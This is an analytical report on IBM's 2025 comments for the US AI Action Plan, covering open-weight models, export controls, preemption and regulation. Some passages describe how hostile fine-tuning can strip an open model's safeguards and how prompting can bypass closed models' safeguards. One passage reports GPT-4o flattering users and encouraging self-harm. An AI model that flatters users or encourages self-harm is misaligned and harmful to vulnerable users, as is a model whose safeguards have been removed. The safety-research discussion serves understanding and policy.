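# IBM's Submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan (March 2025)

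## What did the White House ask, and what did IBM answer?

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, the national AI strategy that President Trump had ordered the month before. IBM, the American computing company, replied with a two-page letter and a seven-page paper. In *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), dated 28 February, IBM asked the government to support AI models anyone can download, promote American AI abroad, regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves, and use much more AI in its own offices.

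### The order and the request for comments

The AI Action Plan goes back to Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025, three days after taking office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave three presidential advisers (for science, for AI and crypto, and for national security) 180 days to write a plan that would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump had already revoked the Biden administration's main AI order. He now told the same advisers to review everything agencies had done under that order and identify anything that hindered the new policy, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind it.

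On 6 February, the National Science Foundation issued a *Request for Information* (2025) for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A request for information (RFI) invites the public to comment before officials write a policy. This one listed about twenty subjects, from chips and energy to procurement and export controls, with no set questions. It encouraged people to suggest concrete actions on any of them, in at most 15 pages, by 15 March. Because respondents could choose their subjects, an omission is hard to interpret, although IBM used only nine pages and cannot have left much out for lack of space. Respondents also had to agree that the government could reuse their words without attribution, so the finished plan could include IBM's wording without citing it.

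The comments came to 10,068 after officials had removed duplicates and submissions that did not address the request, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, a page of the federal computing-research office that collected them. NITRD (2025) dates their publication to 24 April. (The White House announcement gives the comment period as seven weeks, but the dates in the notice leave a little over five.)

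The White House released the Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure and global influence (Friedler, 2025, *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan*).

### The four priorities

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and responsible technology officer, signed the letter. Ryan Hagemann, IBM's global AI policy issue lead, posted it on LinkedIn in early March, so the public could read it before April, according to Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy*. The letter's tone is warm towards the administration. Montgomery wrote that a "permissive regulatory regime" would bring a new American golden age.

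IBM's first priority is open-source AI. A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. IBM mostly uses "open source" or just "open" for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It asked the government not to disfavor these models and to pay for shared computing power and data for outside developers, for instance by funding the National AI Research Resource, a federal program for that purpose.

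Under the second heading, "AI diplomacy", IBM wanted the State Department's office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technologies to lead a strategy for spreading American AI abroad. Hagemann wrote on LinkedIn that he was "particularly bullish" on this proposal because the office already existed and lacked only an agenda. Under the same heading, IBM said export controls, which limit what companies may send to other countries, should apply to hardware and not to model weights. It also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, to keep promoting standards that industry had helped to write, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems.

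The third priority is risk-based regulation, IBM's term for rules that grow stricter with the harm a use of AI could do. IBM asked for a federal law that would override state laws on the same subject (preemption), and it did not want that law to require third-party audits, in which an independent body checks an AI system or its developer. IBM did not mention the AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that tested advanced models together with their developers. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

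The fourth priority is the use of AI inside government. It got the least attention at the time. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* summarized IBM's other three requests and left this one out. It is also the request closest to something IBM was already selling to the federal government.

### AI in government operations

IBM based this part of its case on M-19-16, a memo from Trump's first term. Russell Vought issued it in April 2019 as acting director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, and was back as director when IBM wrote its submission. The memo concerns shared services, in which one provider runs a system such as payroll for many agencies, so that each agency doesn't need its own.

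Vought (2019), in *Centralized Mission Support Capabilities for the Federal Government*, put the cost of hiring transactions, finance, travel and payroll at more than $25 billion a year, much of it for work that agencies duplicated. Under his plan, OMB and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, would identify functions that agencies could share. OMB would then name a lead agency for each function to run a marketplace of systems and services for the others. Once OMB had provisionally picked a lead agency, no other agency could seek to buy its own new system for that function unless OMB, among others, approved a business case for it.

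Vought expected savings of "as much as 5-30 percent". On $25 billion, that would be $1.25 billion to $7.5 billion a year, though Vought did not calculate this himself. The percentages come from an article about shared services in general by Gartner, a consultancy. They are a hope based on the private sector, and nobody had measured such savings in the federal government.

IBM said the Biden administration had kept the approach and moved towards platforms that private companies host in commercial clouds. These platforms already hold agencies' data and procedures, and in many cases the vendors have built machine learning and generative AI into them. An agency that moves onto such a platform therefore gets the AI too, and gets newer AI whenever the vendor upgrades. For this reason, IBM made its one concrete recommendation, that the administration should designate proven shared platforms as the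 preferred way to bring AI into existing government functions.

It then named five areas where it expected quick results:

- fraud, waste and abuse, where analytics would pick out irregular payments and predict risks;
- IT modernization, where agencies would use commercially hosted platforms to get off old systems faster;
- cybersecurity, with systems that adapt as threats change;
- human resources, through one industry-hosted platform for all agencies, with AI assistants for employees and automated payroll, benefits, time entry and performance management;
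- manual processes such as data entry and form handling, which IBM wanted agencies to "ruthlessly eliminate".

The 2019 memo supports about half of this. It favors sharing, and the *Sharing Quality Services Memo Release* (2019) lists replacing antiquated technology among its aims, as IBM does. But the memo does not mention AI or state a preference for commercial hosting. A platform that an agency ran on its own servers would satisfy Vought's text just as well. IBM, or by its account the Biden administration, added the preference for commercial hosts, and IBM needed to argue for it separately.

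IBM's argument is thin. It called the commercial platforms "highly cost-effective" because the provider bears the whole burden of updates and infrastructure. But the provider presumably recovers that expense through the fees agencies pay, so the saving depends on the price, which IBM did not give. This part of the paper has no footnotes or savings figure, and it names no agencies, budgets or dates for the five areas. IBM also did not say how an agency should deal with mistakes by an AI system that flags people's claims as fraudulent, although elsewhere in the paper it argued that regulators should look hardest at AI decisions with serious effects on individuals.

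A project that IBM did not mention offers better evidence for sharing. In December 2024, less than three months before the submission, GSA chose IBM to run a single travel and expense service for the civilian agencies. Washington Technology's *IBM wins $930M federal employee travel system contract* (2024) put the contract at up to $930.5 million over 15 years. GSA expected the service to cover 124 agencies and more than a million travelers, with everyone moved over by June 2027. It also expected the service to reduce the kind of duplication Vought had complained about, by replacing more than 30 separate data models with one.

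The project also gives some idea of what it takes to set up a shared service. In 2025 GSA hired a second contractor, Genesis Consulting, whose duties include making sure that IBM configures the system to fit GSA's policies and the contract. According to Washington Technology's *GSA picks Genesis Consulting to check IBM’s travel system work* (2025), GSA justified the award partly by saying that any lapse in this support would seriously disrupt a service the whole government needs. By then, GSA and two other federal bodies had begun moving to the new system. GSA has since named the service GO.gov, and expected its website to go live in November 2025.

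The government has broadly moved toward the centralization IBM favored. Wakeman (2026), in *GSA’s centralization push is a return to its roots*, found GSA still consolidating government purchasing in June 2026. By August, GSA's OneGov program of government-wide deals with vendors had saved more than $1.6 billion, according to Robles (2026), in *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*. There is little reason to credit IBM with any of this, since GSA's acting acquisition chief told Wakeman that the drive follows the mission the Hoover Commission gave the agency 77 years earlier.

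### What IBM sells

IBM is mainly a software and consulting company. IBM's *2025 Annual Report* lists revenue of $67.5 billion, with about 45% from software and most of the rest from consulting and infrastructure such as mainframes. The software business includes Red Hat, which sells open-source products to companies. IBM also develops Granite, a family of open AI models.

Whether a customer picks Granite matters little to IBM. IBM told investors that clients can use its own models, other companies' models, or open ones from the likes of Meta and Mistral. It earns its money on the software and advice around the model, so a good supply of free models keeps down the price of something its customers need. IBM also depends on open-source code that other people write. In its *Form 10-K* (2026), a yearly filing that must disclose risks to investors, IBM warns that it might be unable to develop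 new technology if the outside programmers who maintain that code stopped doing so. Government restrictions on open weights would interfere with this business, so IBM has good reason to oppose them.

The diplomacy request also fits IBM's business. About 60% of its revenue comes from outside the United States, and its 10-K lists export restrictions and foreign AI rules among its risks. IBM also made a minor request that distributors be free to handle certain chip exports under a Biden-era rule, which suits a company that sells partly through distributors and resellers.

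IBM's interest in regulation is less clear-cut. Any company that sells in all fifty states would rather comply with one law, and a ban on mandatory audits would spare IBM some expense. But rules on uses of AI would fall on the businesses that deploy it, meaning IBM's customers and sometimes IBM itself. IBM also sells software for governing AI systems, though, and could profit from the documentation rules it was prepared to accept.

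James Kavanaugh, IBM's chief financial officer, told analysts in April 2025 that the federal business brought in less than 5% of revenue, according to Washington Technology's *IBM lays out what it knows (so far)* (2025). On 2024 revenue of $62.8 billion, that is under about $3.1 billion. About 60% of the federal business was consulting, which the administration had begun to cut. IBM had lost "a handful of contracts" and less than $100 million of future work. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive, defended the remaining work as essential, citing veterans' benefit claims and payroll systems. Claims processing and payroll both appear in the submission as work for shared platforms, and the cover letter adds travel. A policy of preferring such platforms would have favored IBM in work it already did, and a 15-year platform contract is probably harder to cancel than a consulting job.

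IBM can have a stake in shared services and still be right about them. Vought, who had no contract to win, recommended them more than five years before GSA picked IBM to run federal travel. But his memo is not entirely independent of IBM. To show that sharing cuts costs, he cited two companies in a footnote, Procter & Gamble and IBM. He took the figure for IBM, $9 billion saved or avoided, from a 2011 publication of the IBM Center for the Business of Government.

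## Why did IBM want open models protected, and does its evidence hold?

Open models are the only one of IBM's four priorities for which it cited research. IBM argued that when many people can inspect a model, they find and fix more of its flaws, and that researchers need the weights to invent new safety techniques. It said more start-ups and universities can compete if they can download a model instead of paying to train one. It also argued that if developers abroad build on American models, technological power stays within America's sphere of influence. In IBM's view, the risks of open weights lacked "robust, transparent scientific evidence", and it concluded that the government should not restrict them.

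IBM's point about competition is less disputed than its points about safety and influence, which need more checking. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, studied open weights on President Biden's orders. According to its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), open weights bring in developers with fewer resources, reduce a few large companies' control of the market, and let users run a model without sharing their data.

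### Inspection and safety research

The idea that more reviewers find more flaws comes from open-source software, where anyone can read the code and fix mistakes. A model's weights are harder to read than code, and developers often publish them without the training data, so outsiders learn what a model does mostly by testing it.

IBM's argument that openness helps people find flaws is stronger than its argument that openness helps patch them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models. They noted that outsiders who have the weights can check a developer's claims, attack the model with the tools a real adversary would use, and study its internal workings. But a company that hosts its own model can repair it for everyone at once, while a repair to an open model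 reaches only the people who choose to install it.

IBM relied on one paper for its claim about safety research. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to release a model that people could use for its intended purpose but could not easily adapt to a particular harmful one. Adapting a model usually means fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples of the new task. Fine-tuning takes far less data than training a model from scratch, and Henderson and colleagues wanted to deny attackers that advantage.

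Their training procedure has two loops. The inner loop simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for several steps. The outer loop adjusts the original weights so that the attacker would have done worse, while keeping the model good at the task its makers want. To measure the result, they took the best score an attacker could reach from the released weights and subtracted the best score from random weights, with the same data and the same limit on attempts. If the difference is zero or less, the attacker gained nothing by downloading the model.

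They tested this on short professional biographies. The model was supposed to identify a person's profession but be hard to train to identify gender. They replaced the pronouns with neutral ones, because otherwise even a random model learned the gender task from ten examples. After 50,000 training steps, they gave the attacker 50 tries at finding the best settings, and repeated the search six times. The treated model was almost no better than a random one at learning gender, and it could still identify professions. An older method, without the simulated fine-tuning, had no apparent effect on the attacker.

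The result is clever, but IBM misdescribed it. IBM wrote that the work was "only possible" because the researchers had open weights for "cutting-edge models". Henderson and colleagues used BERT-tiny, a miniature version of Google's 2018 language model BERT, to save on computing costs, and they called the experiment small-scale. A university laboratory could probably have trained a model of that size itself. The researchers also wrote that making models available without restriction "comes at some cost to safety", which they were trying to reduce.

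IBM could have made the same point better by citing DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, credited its release with making independent safety research possible. Their review, which Henderson co-authored, also covers how defenses like his have fared. They knew of none that outside testers had found to withstand more than several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. They wrote that anyone can undo the safeguards of any model with enough such fine-tuning.

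Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising, because the model then never learns it. In some experiments this greatly reduced what a model knew about hazardous biology, but a version of it did not work on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. A model that never learned a subject can also answer questions about it if the user supplies the relevant text. Open weights do help safety research, but that research has so far not produced a reliable safeguard.

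### The evidence on risk

IBM relied on two sources to show that the risk was unproven. The first was the NTIA study, which IBM quoted as concluding that the "government should not restrict the availability of open model weights." The corresponding sentence in NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* ends with "at this time". NTIA's fact sheet has a similar limit, advising against restrictions "for currently available systems" (NTIA, 2024).

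The missing words matter because NTIA had considered whether the government should restrict model weights, monitor the risks and prepare to act, or accept or promote openness, and it chose monitoring. IBM used the study to support something close to promotion, which NTIA had warned would make it harder for officials to understand new risks and prepare for them. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out. It wanted the government to list specific risks, choose a warning sign and a threshold for each, and consider restricting weights if a model crossed one. It was also willing to compel audits where appropriate, while IBM opposed mandatory third-party audits.

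IBM reported NTIA's immediate advice correctly but left out the conditions attached to it. It also argued that any conclusion about managing these risks was premature, which, if true, would apply to IBM's own conclusion too.

The second source came from RAND, an American research institute. According to IBM, RAND had found that leading AI models gave bad actors no advantage in biology beyond what a simple Google search offers. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) assigned 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan for one of four scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models, which RAND did not name. Experts in biology and security then scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9.

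Teams with a model averaged 3.30, and teams without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, so chance could easily account for the gap. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

With so few teams, though, the study could have missed a real effect. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between the teams' members probably mattered much more than access to a model, and they wanted future studies to include more teams and more models. They had tested only planning, not laboratory work, using models from the summer of 2023, and they advised people to keep watching newer ones. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND's conclusion might overstate what a study of planning alone could show. On 3 February 2025, less than four weeks before the date on IBM's letter, RAND also posted a *Nature* commentary by Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) titled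 *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*.

Another problem, and the main one for open weights, is that one of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. Those refusals are presumably part of the reason the model gave no advantage, but someone who holds a model's weights can train it to stop refusing. The study therefore provides little evidence about an open model without its safeguards, which is the case people worry about.

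Better evidence for IBM's side was published a year after its letter. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted a series of real laboratory tasks relevant to virology. Half had only the internet, and half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The trial improves on RAND's study because it tested practical work and removed at least some of the safeguards.

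The study doesn't settle the matter, because only nine people finished. Participants with models tended to get further through the steps, and when Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated about 1.4 times the success rate on a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which covers anything from a modest handicap to a substantial advantage. The models also date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Casper and colleagues noted that the developers of the leading closed models had reported by then that their systems were approaching critical risk thresholds. IBM wrote in February 2025 that there was no advantage, which a small study that finds no difference cannot establish. It could fairly have written that nobody had shown a large effect.

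### Released weights cannot be recalled

Even if the risk is small today, a developer cannot take an open model back. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do that with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. Tse and colleagues call open releases "one-directional" because a company can release a closed model openly later but can't reverse an open release.

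This changes what a lack of evidence should mean for policy, because delaying a model that turns out to be safe loses some months of benefit, but a developer who releases one that turns out to be dangerous has no remedy. NTIA wanted officials to watch the best closed models for early warning, since open models would probably acquire the same abilities later. It called the interval the "policymaking runway". Restrictions work best before the first open model with a given ability comes out.

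Officials now have little time to prepare for open models with dangerous abilities. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. General test scores are only a rough guide to dangerous abilities. But if open models gained those abilities after a similar delay, officials would have about three months between the first closed model to cross a danger threshold and the first open one.

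IBM did not discuss the problem of recall. Its best reply would start from marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Henderson and colleagues, a source IBM used, observed that keeping weights closed works only if every capable developer does it, because an attacker can otherwise use an equally good open model. As long as anyone can download Kimi, an American ban on a weaker model would protect hardly anybody.

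Closed models aren't safe either. Meta once gave out the weights of its Llama model only on request, and they leaked online anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that users can still bypass the safeguards of even heavily protected closed models through prompting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that keeping a model closed might itself cause harm by hindering open science or concentrating a great deal of power, but also that opening some models might enable acute misuse.

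This is a good reply for any model that trails the open ones already in circulation. It fails for the first open model with a new and dangerous ability, because releasing that model does add to the risk. It would be sensible to test such a model before release, including versions with their safeguards deliberately removed. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a test of that kind. IBM did not ask for such tests. It wanted regulation to be based on how AI is used, whether the model is open or closed, which does not address the one way in which open models really are different.

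### Computing power, diplomacy and chips

IBM asked for shared computing power because running a large model costs money even when downloading it is free. It suggested funding the National AI Research Resource, creating a National Compute Strategy, and better coordinating programs that combine public and private computing. It did not explain what the strategy would contain or what the proposals would cost. NTIA had also mentioned the research resource as a way to support research into the risks and benefits of open models.

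IBM asked policymakers not to put "a thumb on the scale against open", but it also asked for public computing for open developers and a diplomatic campaign on their behalf. Those measures would go beyond neutrality and favor open developers, though there may be good reasons to do that.

IBM's larger idea was a diplomatic campaign. It described technology as the third leg of American diplomacy, beside trade and military cooperation. It drew on Senator Todd Young's suggestion of a formal program for exporting American computing, AI or biotechnology, modeled on the one through which Washington sells arms to other governments. IBM wanted the State Department's Special Envoy office to spread open models, protect American companies' access to foreign markets, and defend the fair use doctrine, which developers rely on when they train models on copyrighted work. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework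 would help bring allies' policies closer to America's.

IBM wanted export controls to cover only hardware, and suggested limiting how many AI chips a target country could run together in one data center or region. One practical reason to leave out model weights is that anyone can copy a file, whereas officials can count chips. Henderson and colleagues cited an earlier argument that people would evade controls on general-purpose models just as they pirate software. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered the weights of some advanced closed models but exempted published ones, so the restriction on open weights that IBM argued against was not in the rule.

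But Henderson and colleagues also explained why hardware controls may not be enough. Training a large model takes a great many specialized chips, but adapting or running a finished one can take far fewer. An American developer who publishes a strong model's weights gives every country a model that has already been trained, including the countries whose access to chips Washington is trying to limit.

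IBM thought the gain in influence was worth it, but offered no evidence of that influence, and it isn't obvious how it would work. The developer of an open model can't switch off copies that people have already downloaded, and often can't tell who is using them. Any influence would have to come from users' attachment to familiar tools and standards, which may be weak. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) found that African developers choose models for practical reasons of affordability, access and agency. Developers who choose on those grounds will probably leave an American model when a cheaper one comes along.

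### The Action Plan and the Chinese lead

The Action Plan of July 2025 was close to IBM's position on open models. It endorsed them for start-ups, researchers, and organizations with data too sensitive to send to a vendor. It also described them as having geostrategic value because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. The administration let developers decide whether to release a model and promised a supportive environment. The plan also proposed working with technology companies to widen researchers' access to computing through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource. Officials received so many comments that IBM's influence on the plan is impossible to isolate.

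The administration chose a different lead agency for exports. On the day the plan came out, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program in consultation with the State Department. Groups of companies propose complete packages of hardware, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government can help with financing. The program is closer to Senator Young's export program than to IBM's plan for the Special Envoy. A package may include an open model, but spreading open models is not the program's main purpose.

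Chinese developers have done much of what IBM wanted American ones to do. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Mozilla report put Chinese open models four months behind the American frontier and far cheaper. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argued that the American focus on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. In Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo trails the Chinese model Kimi by a further 84 days.

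IBM's warning about foreign competition has therefore held up better than its confidence in "American open source AI leadership". Government restrictions probably don't explain the gap, since Washington let developers decide whether to release their models' weights. A more likely reason is that American companies often keep their best models closed, as NTIA noted in 2024. IBM mainly asked the government not to restrict open weights, which gives those companies no new reason to release them.

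## What rules did IBM want, and who would set standards and test models?

IBM wanted the government to regulate what people do with AI, not the technology itself. It compared AI to a tool, which anyone can misuse but governments regulate only through its uses. Christina Montgomery, who signed the 2025 letter, had made the same argument to senators two years earlier. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023), she said that a wrench can help build a desk or an airplane, and that the rules for those two products depend on their use, not on the wrench.

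The principle works well when the harm depends on where a model is used. The same language model can recommend a restaurant or help a bank reject a loan application, and only the loan decision calls for much regulation. The principle also lets agencies regulate the fields they already know. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reported that IBM opposed a single "super regulator" in its July 2023 comments to the White House and wanted "every agency to be an AI agency".

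But governments do regulate some tools, such as explosives and medicines, before anyone uses them, because they can do serious harm in the wrong hands. IBM itself accepted export controls on AI chips, which limit who can get a tool. A general rule about tools therefore isn't enough to decide how to treat a powerful AI model.

### Four controls and a garbled definition

IBM listed controls that the government could apply to the riskiest uses:

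- voluntary impact assessments and bias testing for high-risk AI, with companies being open about these self-tests;
- definitions of high-risk and prohibited uses;
- clearly separate obligations for developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who put them to use;
- requirements to disclose when people are interacting with AI and which datasets developers used to train the model.

An impact assessment is a study of how a system might affect people, usually done by the company that builds or uses it. IBM did not name any use it wanted prohibited.

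IBM wanted officials to identify risky uses by looking for "consequential decisions", which it defined as decisions with "a material legal or similarly significant effect" on providing or denying a consumer "specifically enumerated appropriate high-risk use cases". As written, this makes no sense, because a use case isn't something a consumer can be given or denied. The definition ends with the aims of harmonizing rules and reducing the burden on companies, which have nothing to do with whether a decision is consequential.

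The opening words match the definition in Colorado's 2024 AI law, which then lists education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. IBM probably meant lawmakers to insert their own short list, and left what looks like a drafting note in its place. Colorado also covered decisions about the cost or terms of these things. IBM's version leaves that out, so it might not cover a lender's decision to approve a loan at a worse rate.

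IBM also wanted the rules to cover only decisions that could harm someone's fundamental rights, and it wanted the administration to regulate only where existing statutes left a gap.

### A hiring tool

Suppose one company trains a general language model, a second builds a résumé-ranking tool on it, and an employer uses the tool to reject applicants. The employer is a deployer, but the second company is harder to classify because it both develops the tool and deploys the model. IBM did not say who would have which obligations, so any division of them is partly a guess.

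If lawmakers put employment on the list, rejecting an applicant would be a consequential decision. The first company would have to disclose the datasets behind its model, and the second would presumably have to do the same for any data it added. The employer would have to tell applicants when they were interacting with AI. That is simple if a chatbot interviews them. But if the tool only scores résumés, applicants never interact with it, and IBM's wording might not require anyone to tell them. The tool's maker and the employer could assess its effects on applicants, but neither would have to.

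Discrimination law would still apply. In an undated essay, IBM's chief executive, Krishna, wrote that companies using AI for employment decisions cannot claim immunity from discrimination charges. But IBM preferred new rules that fill gaps in existing law, and the law already covers discrimination in hiring, so this approach would leave little room for new rules on it. Discrimination can still be hard to prove because a rejected applicant may not know how the AI tool treated other people, and a mandatory assessment could provide evidence of that.

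Now suppose the same model can find and exploit flaws in a hospital's software. Someone who uses it to attack the hospital commits a crime, but no company has made a consequential decision about a consumer. Under IBM's scheme, the model's developer would not have had to test for this ability before release. If the police found the attacker, he or she could be punished afterwards under the rules on use.

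IBM allowed for such cases. It wrote that new ways to regulate foundation models, the general models that companies build products on, "may be warranted at some point", but that imprecise regulation could do too much damage to risk "untested solutions". This concern has some merit, because tests for dangerous abilities were immature in early 2025, and a licensing rule based on a poor test could have kept out small developers without making anyone safer. Krishna had similarly warned in his essay that licensing would raise costs and entrench a few large companies.

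Taken literally, though, the argument would always justify waiting, since a rule stays untested until some government tries it. IBM didn't say what evidence would justify acting. It also didn't distinguish licensing from milder measures, such as requiring developers to publish safety plans or report accidents. Such requirements leave developers free to release their models and would help officials learn whether stricter rules are necessary.

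### Impact assessments went from required to voluntary

IBM has called its approach "precision regulation" since January 2020, when Ryan Hagemann and a colleague set it out in IBM's *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted companies to keep detailed, auditable records of their assessments of high-risk uses. Montgomery testified to senators in 2023 that for higher-risk uses companies "should be required to conduct impact assessments" and to attest that they had done so. By 2025, IBM called the assessments voluntary.

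Several other commitments had also gone:

| Subject | IBM in 2023 | IBM in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments for high-risk uses | Required | Voluntary |
| Monitoring and retesting after deployment | Deployers should do it continually for high-risk systems | Not mentioned |
| Disclosure by model developers | Required for training data and for technical facts about development and performance | Required for training datasets |
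| A lead AI ethics official and an ethics board | Companies must have them, or the government should require them | Not mentioned |
| Federal override of state laws | Supported | Supported |

IBM was tentative even about the disclosure of training data. It listed disclosure among possible requirements, but in its final recommendations it wrote of "incentivizing" openness about training data. IBM did not explain any of these changes. It may have asked for what it thought it could get from a new administration that disliked regulation, or it may have changed its mind.

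IBM's opposition to mandatory third-party audits is less of a reversal. In 2023, Montgomery wanted the government to require assessments, but companies would carry them out themselves. The 2020 paper favored outside certification, but it would be voluntary, and companies that sought it would receive some protection from liability.

IBM gave no reason for opposing mandatory audits. It could have argued that auditors need agreed standards to check against, and that AI has so few that an audit might show little more than that the paperwork was in order. But a company that assesses itself has an interest in the result. Later in 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, urged the White House to mandate independent audits for high-risk AI in areas such as housing, lending and employment, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). Montgomery had used the same three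 areas in 2023 as examples of decisions that need stricter rules. IBM and the center therefore roughly agree on which systems need checking but disagree about who should check them.

### State laws and the attempts to override them

IBM described preemption as perhaps its most important point on regulation. It complained that state bills used conflicting definitions and obligations, that some could take effect as early as 2026, and that many were "poised to wreak havoc" on the American AI industry.

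In written answers to senators in June 2023, IBM had already asked for federal preemption of state laws and for enforcement by expert agencies instead of private lawsuits (Montgomery, 2023, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*). But at that time it also wanted Congress to require impact assessments. In 2025 it asked for a federal law that overrides state laws and "could also include" some guardrails. That would replace binding state rules with lighter, partly voluntary federal ones.

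In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz championed a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from a budget bill. In October, IBM's CEO, Arvind Krishna, told Axios that he was "actually sorry" it had failed, because IBM wanted federal legislation. Asked what the federal government should regulate, he pointed to existing laws on mail fraud and consumer protection and did not name a new rule.

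The administration and some members of Congress kept trying to override state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. In June 2026 a bipartisan proposal in the House would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the override covered laws on AI development. That might have met only part of IBM's request, since state laws on the use of hiring tools could have remained in force, and laws of that kind are the most likely to affect IBM's customers.

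Meanwhile, three large states passed laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models, an approach IBM had advised against. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it similarly requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and imposes fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois went furthest. It is the first state to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

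California's law does not seem to have caused the havoc IBM predicted, since companies based in the state kept releasing stronger models throughout 2026. But this only partly tests IBM's warning, which was about many conflicting laws at once.

Congress is now considering bills that go against IBM's advice on models and on state laws. As of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members had proposed three major bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three has become law.

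### NIST's standards

IBM wanted NIST to keep promoting standards, but the only one it named was the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). In its April 2022 comments on an early draft of the framework, *IBM Response to NIST RFI* (Padilla, 2022), IBM welcomed NIST's decision not to prescribe risk thresholds. It agreed that the acceptable level of risk depends on the use, and that organizations, industries or regulators should set it. It also asked NIST to consider how severe a harm would be as well as how likely, and to distinguish the companies that develop AI systems from those that deploy them.

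Padilla also suggested that the AI RMF should cover only risks within an organization's own control and leave out broader risks to society. That would make it more practical for a company with a hiring tool, but some of the worst things a model might do are risks to society. The framework is useful guidance for managing a product, but it has no thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release, so that decision still has to be made separately.

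The Action Plan kept the framework but told NIST to remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. IBM had not asked for those changes.

### The AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute's job was to test models, which is different from writing standards. IBM's submission never mentioned the institute, so it took no position on whether the administration should keep or close it. IBM opposed mandatory third-party audits, but that doesn't show what it thought of the institute, because developers worked with the institute voluntarily.

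IBM had expressed support for the institute elsewhere. In February 2024, it joined a consortium of more than 200 organizations that the Biden administration launched to work with the institute. PYMNTS's *Over 200 US AI Firms Join Government’s Consortium on Safety* quotes Krishna as saying that the institute would "play a critical role" in making American AI responsible and trustworthy, and that IBM was proud to support it with technology and expertise.

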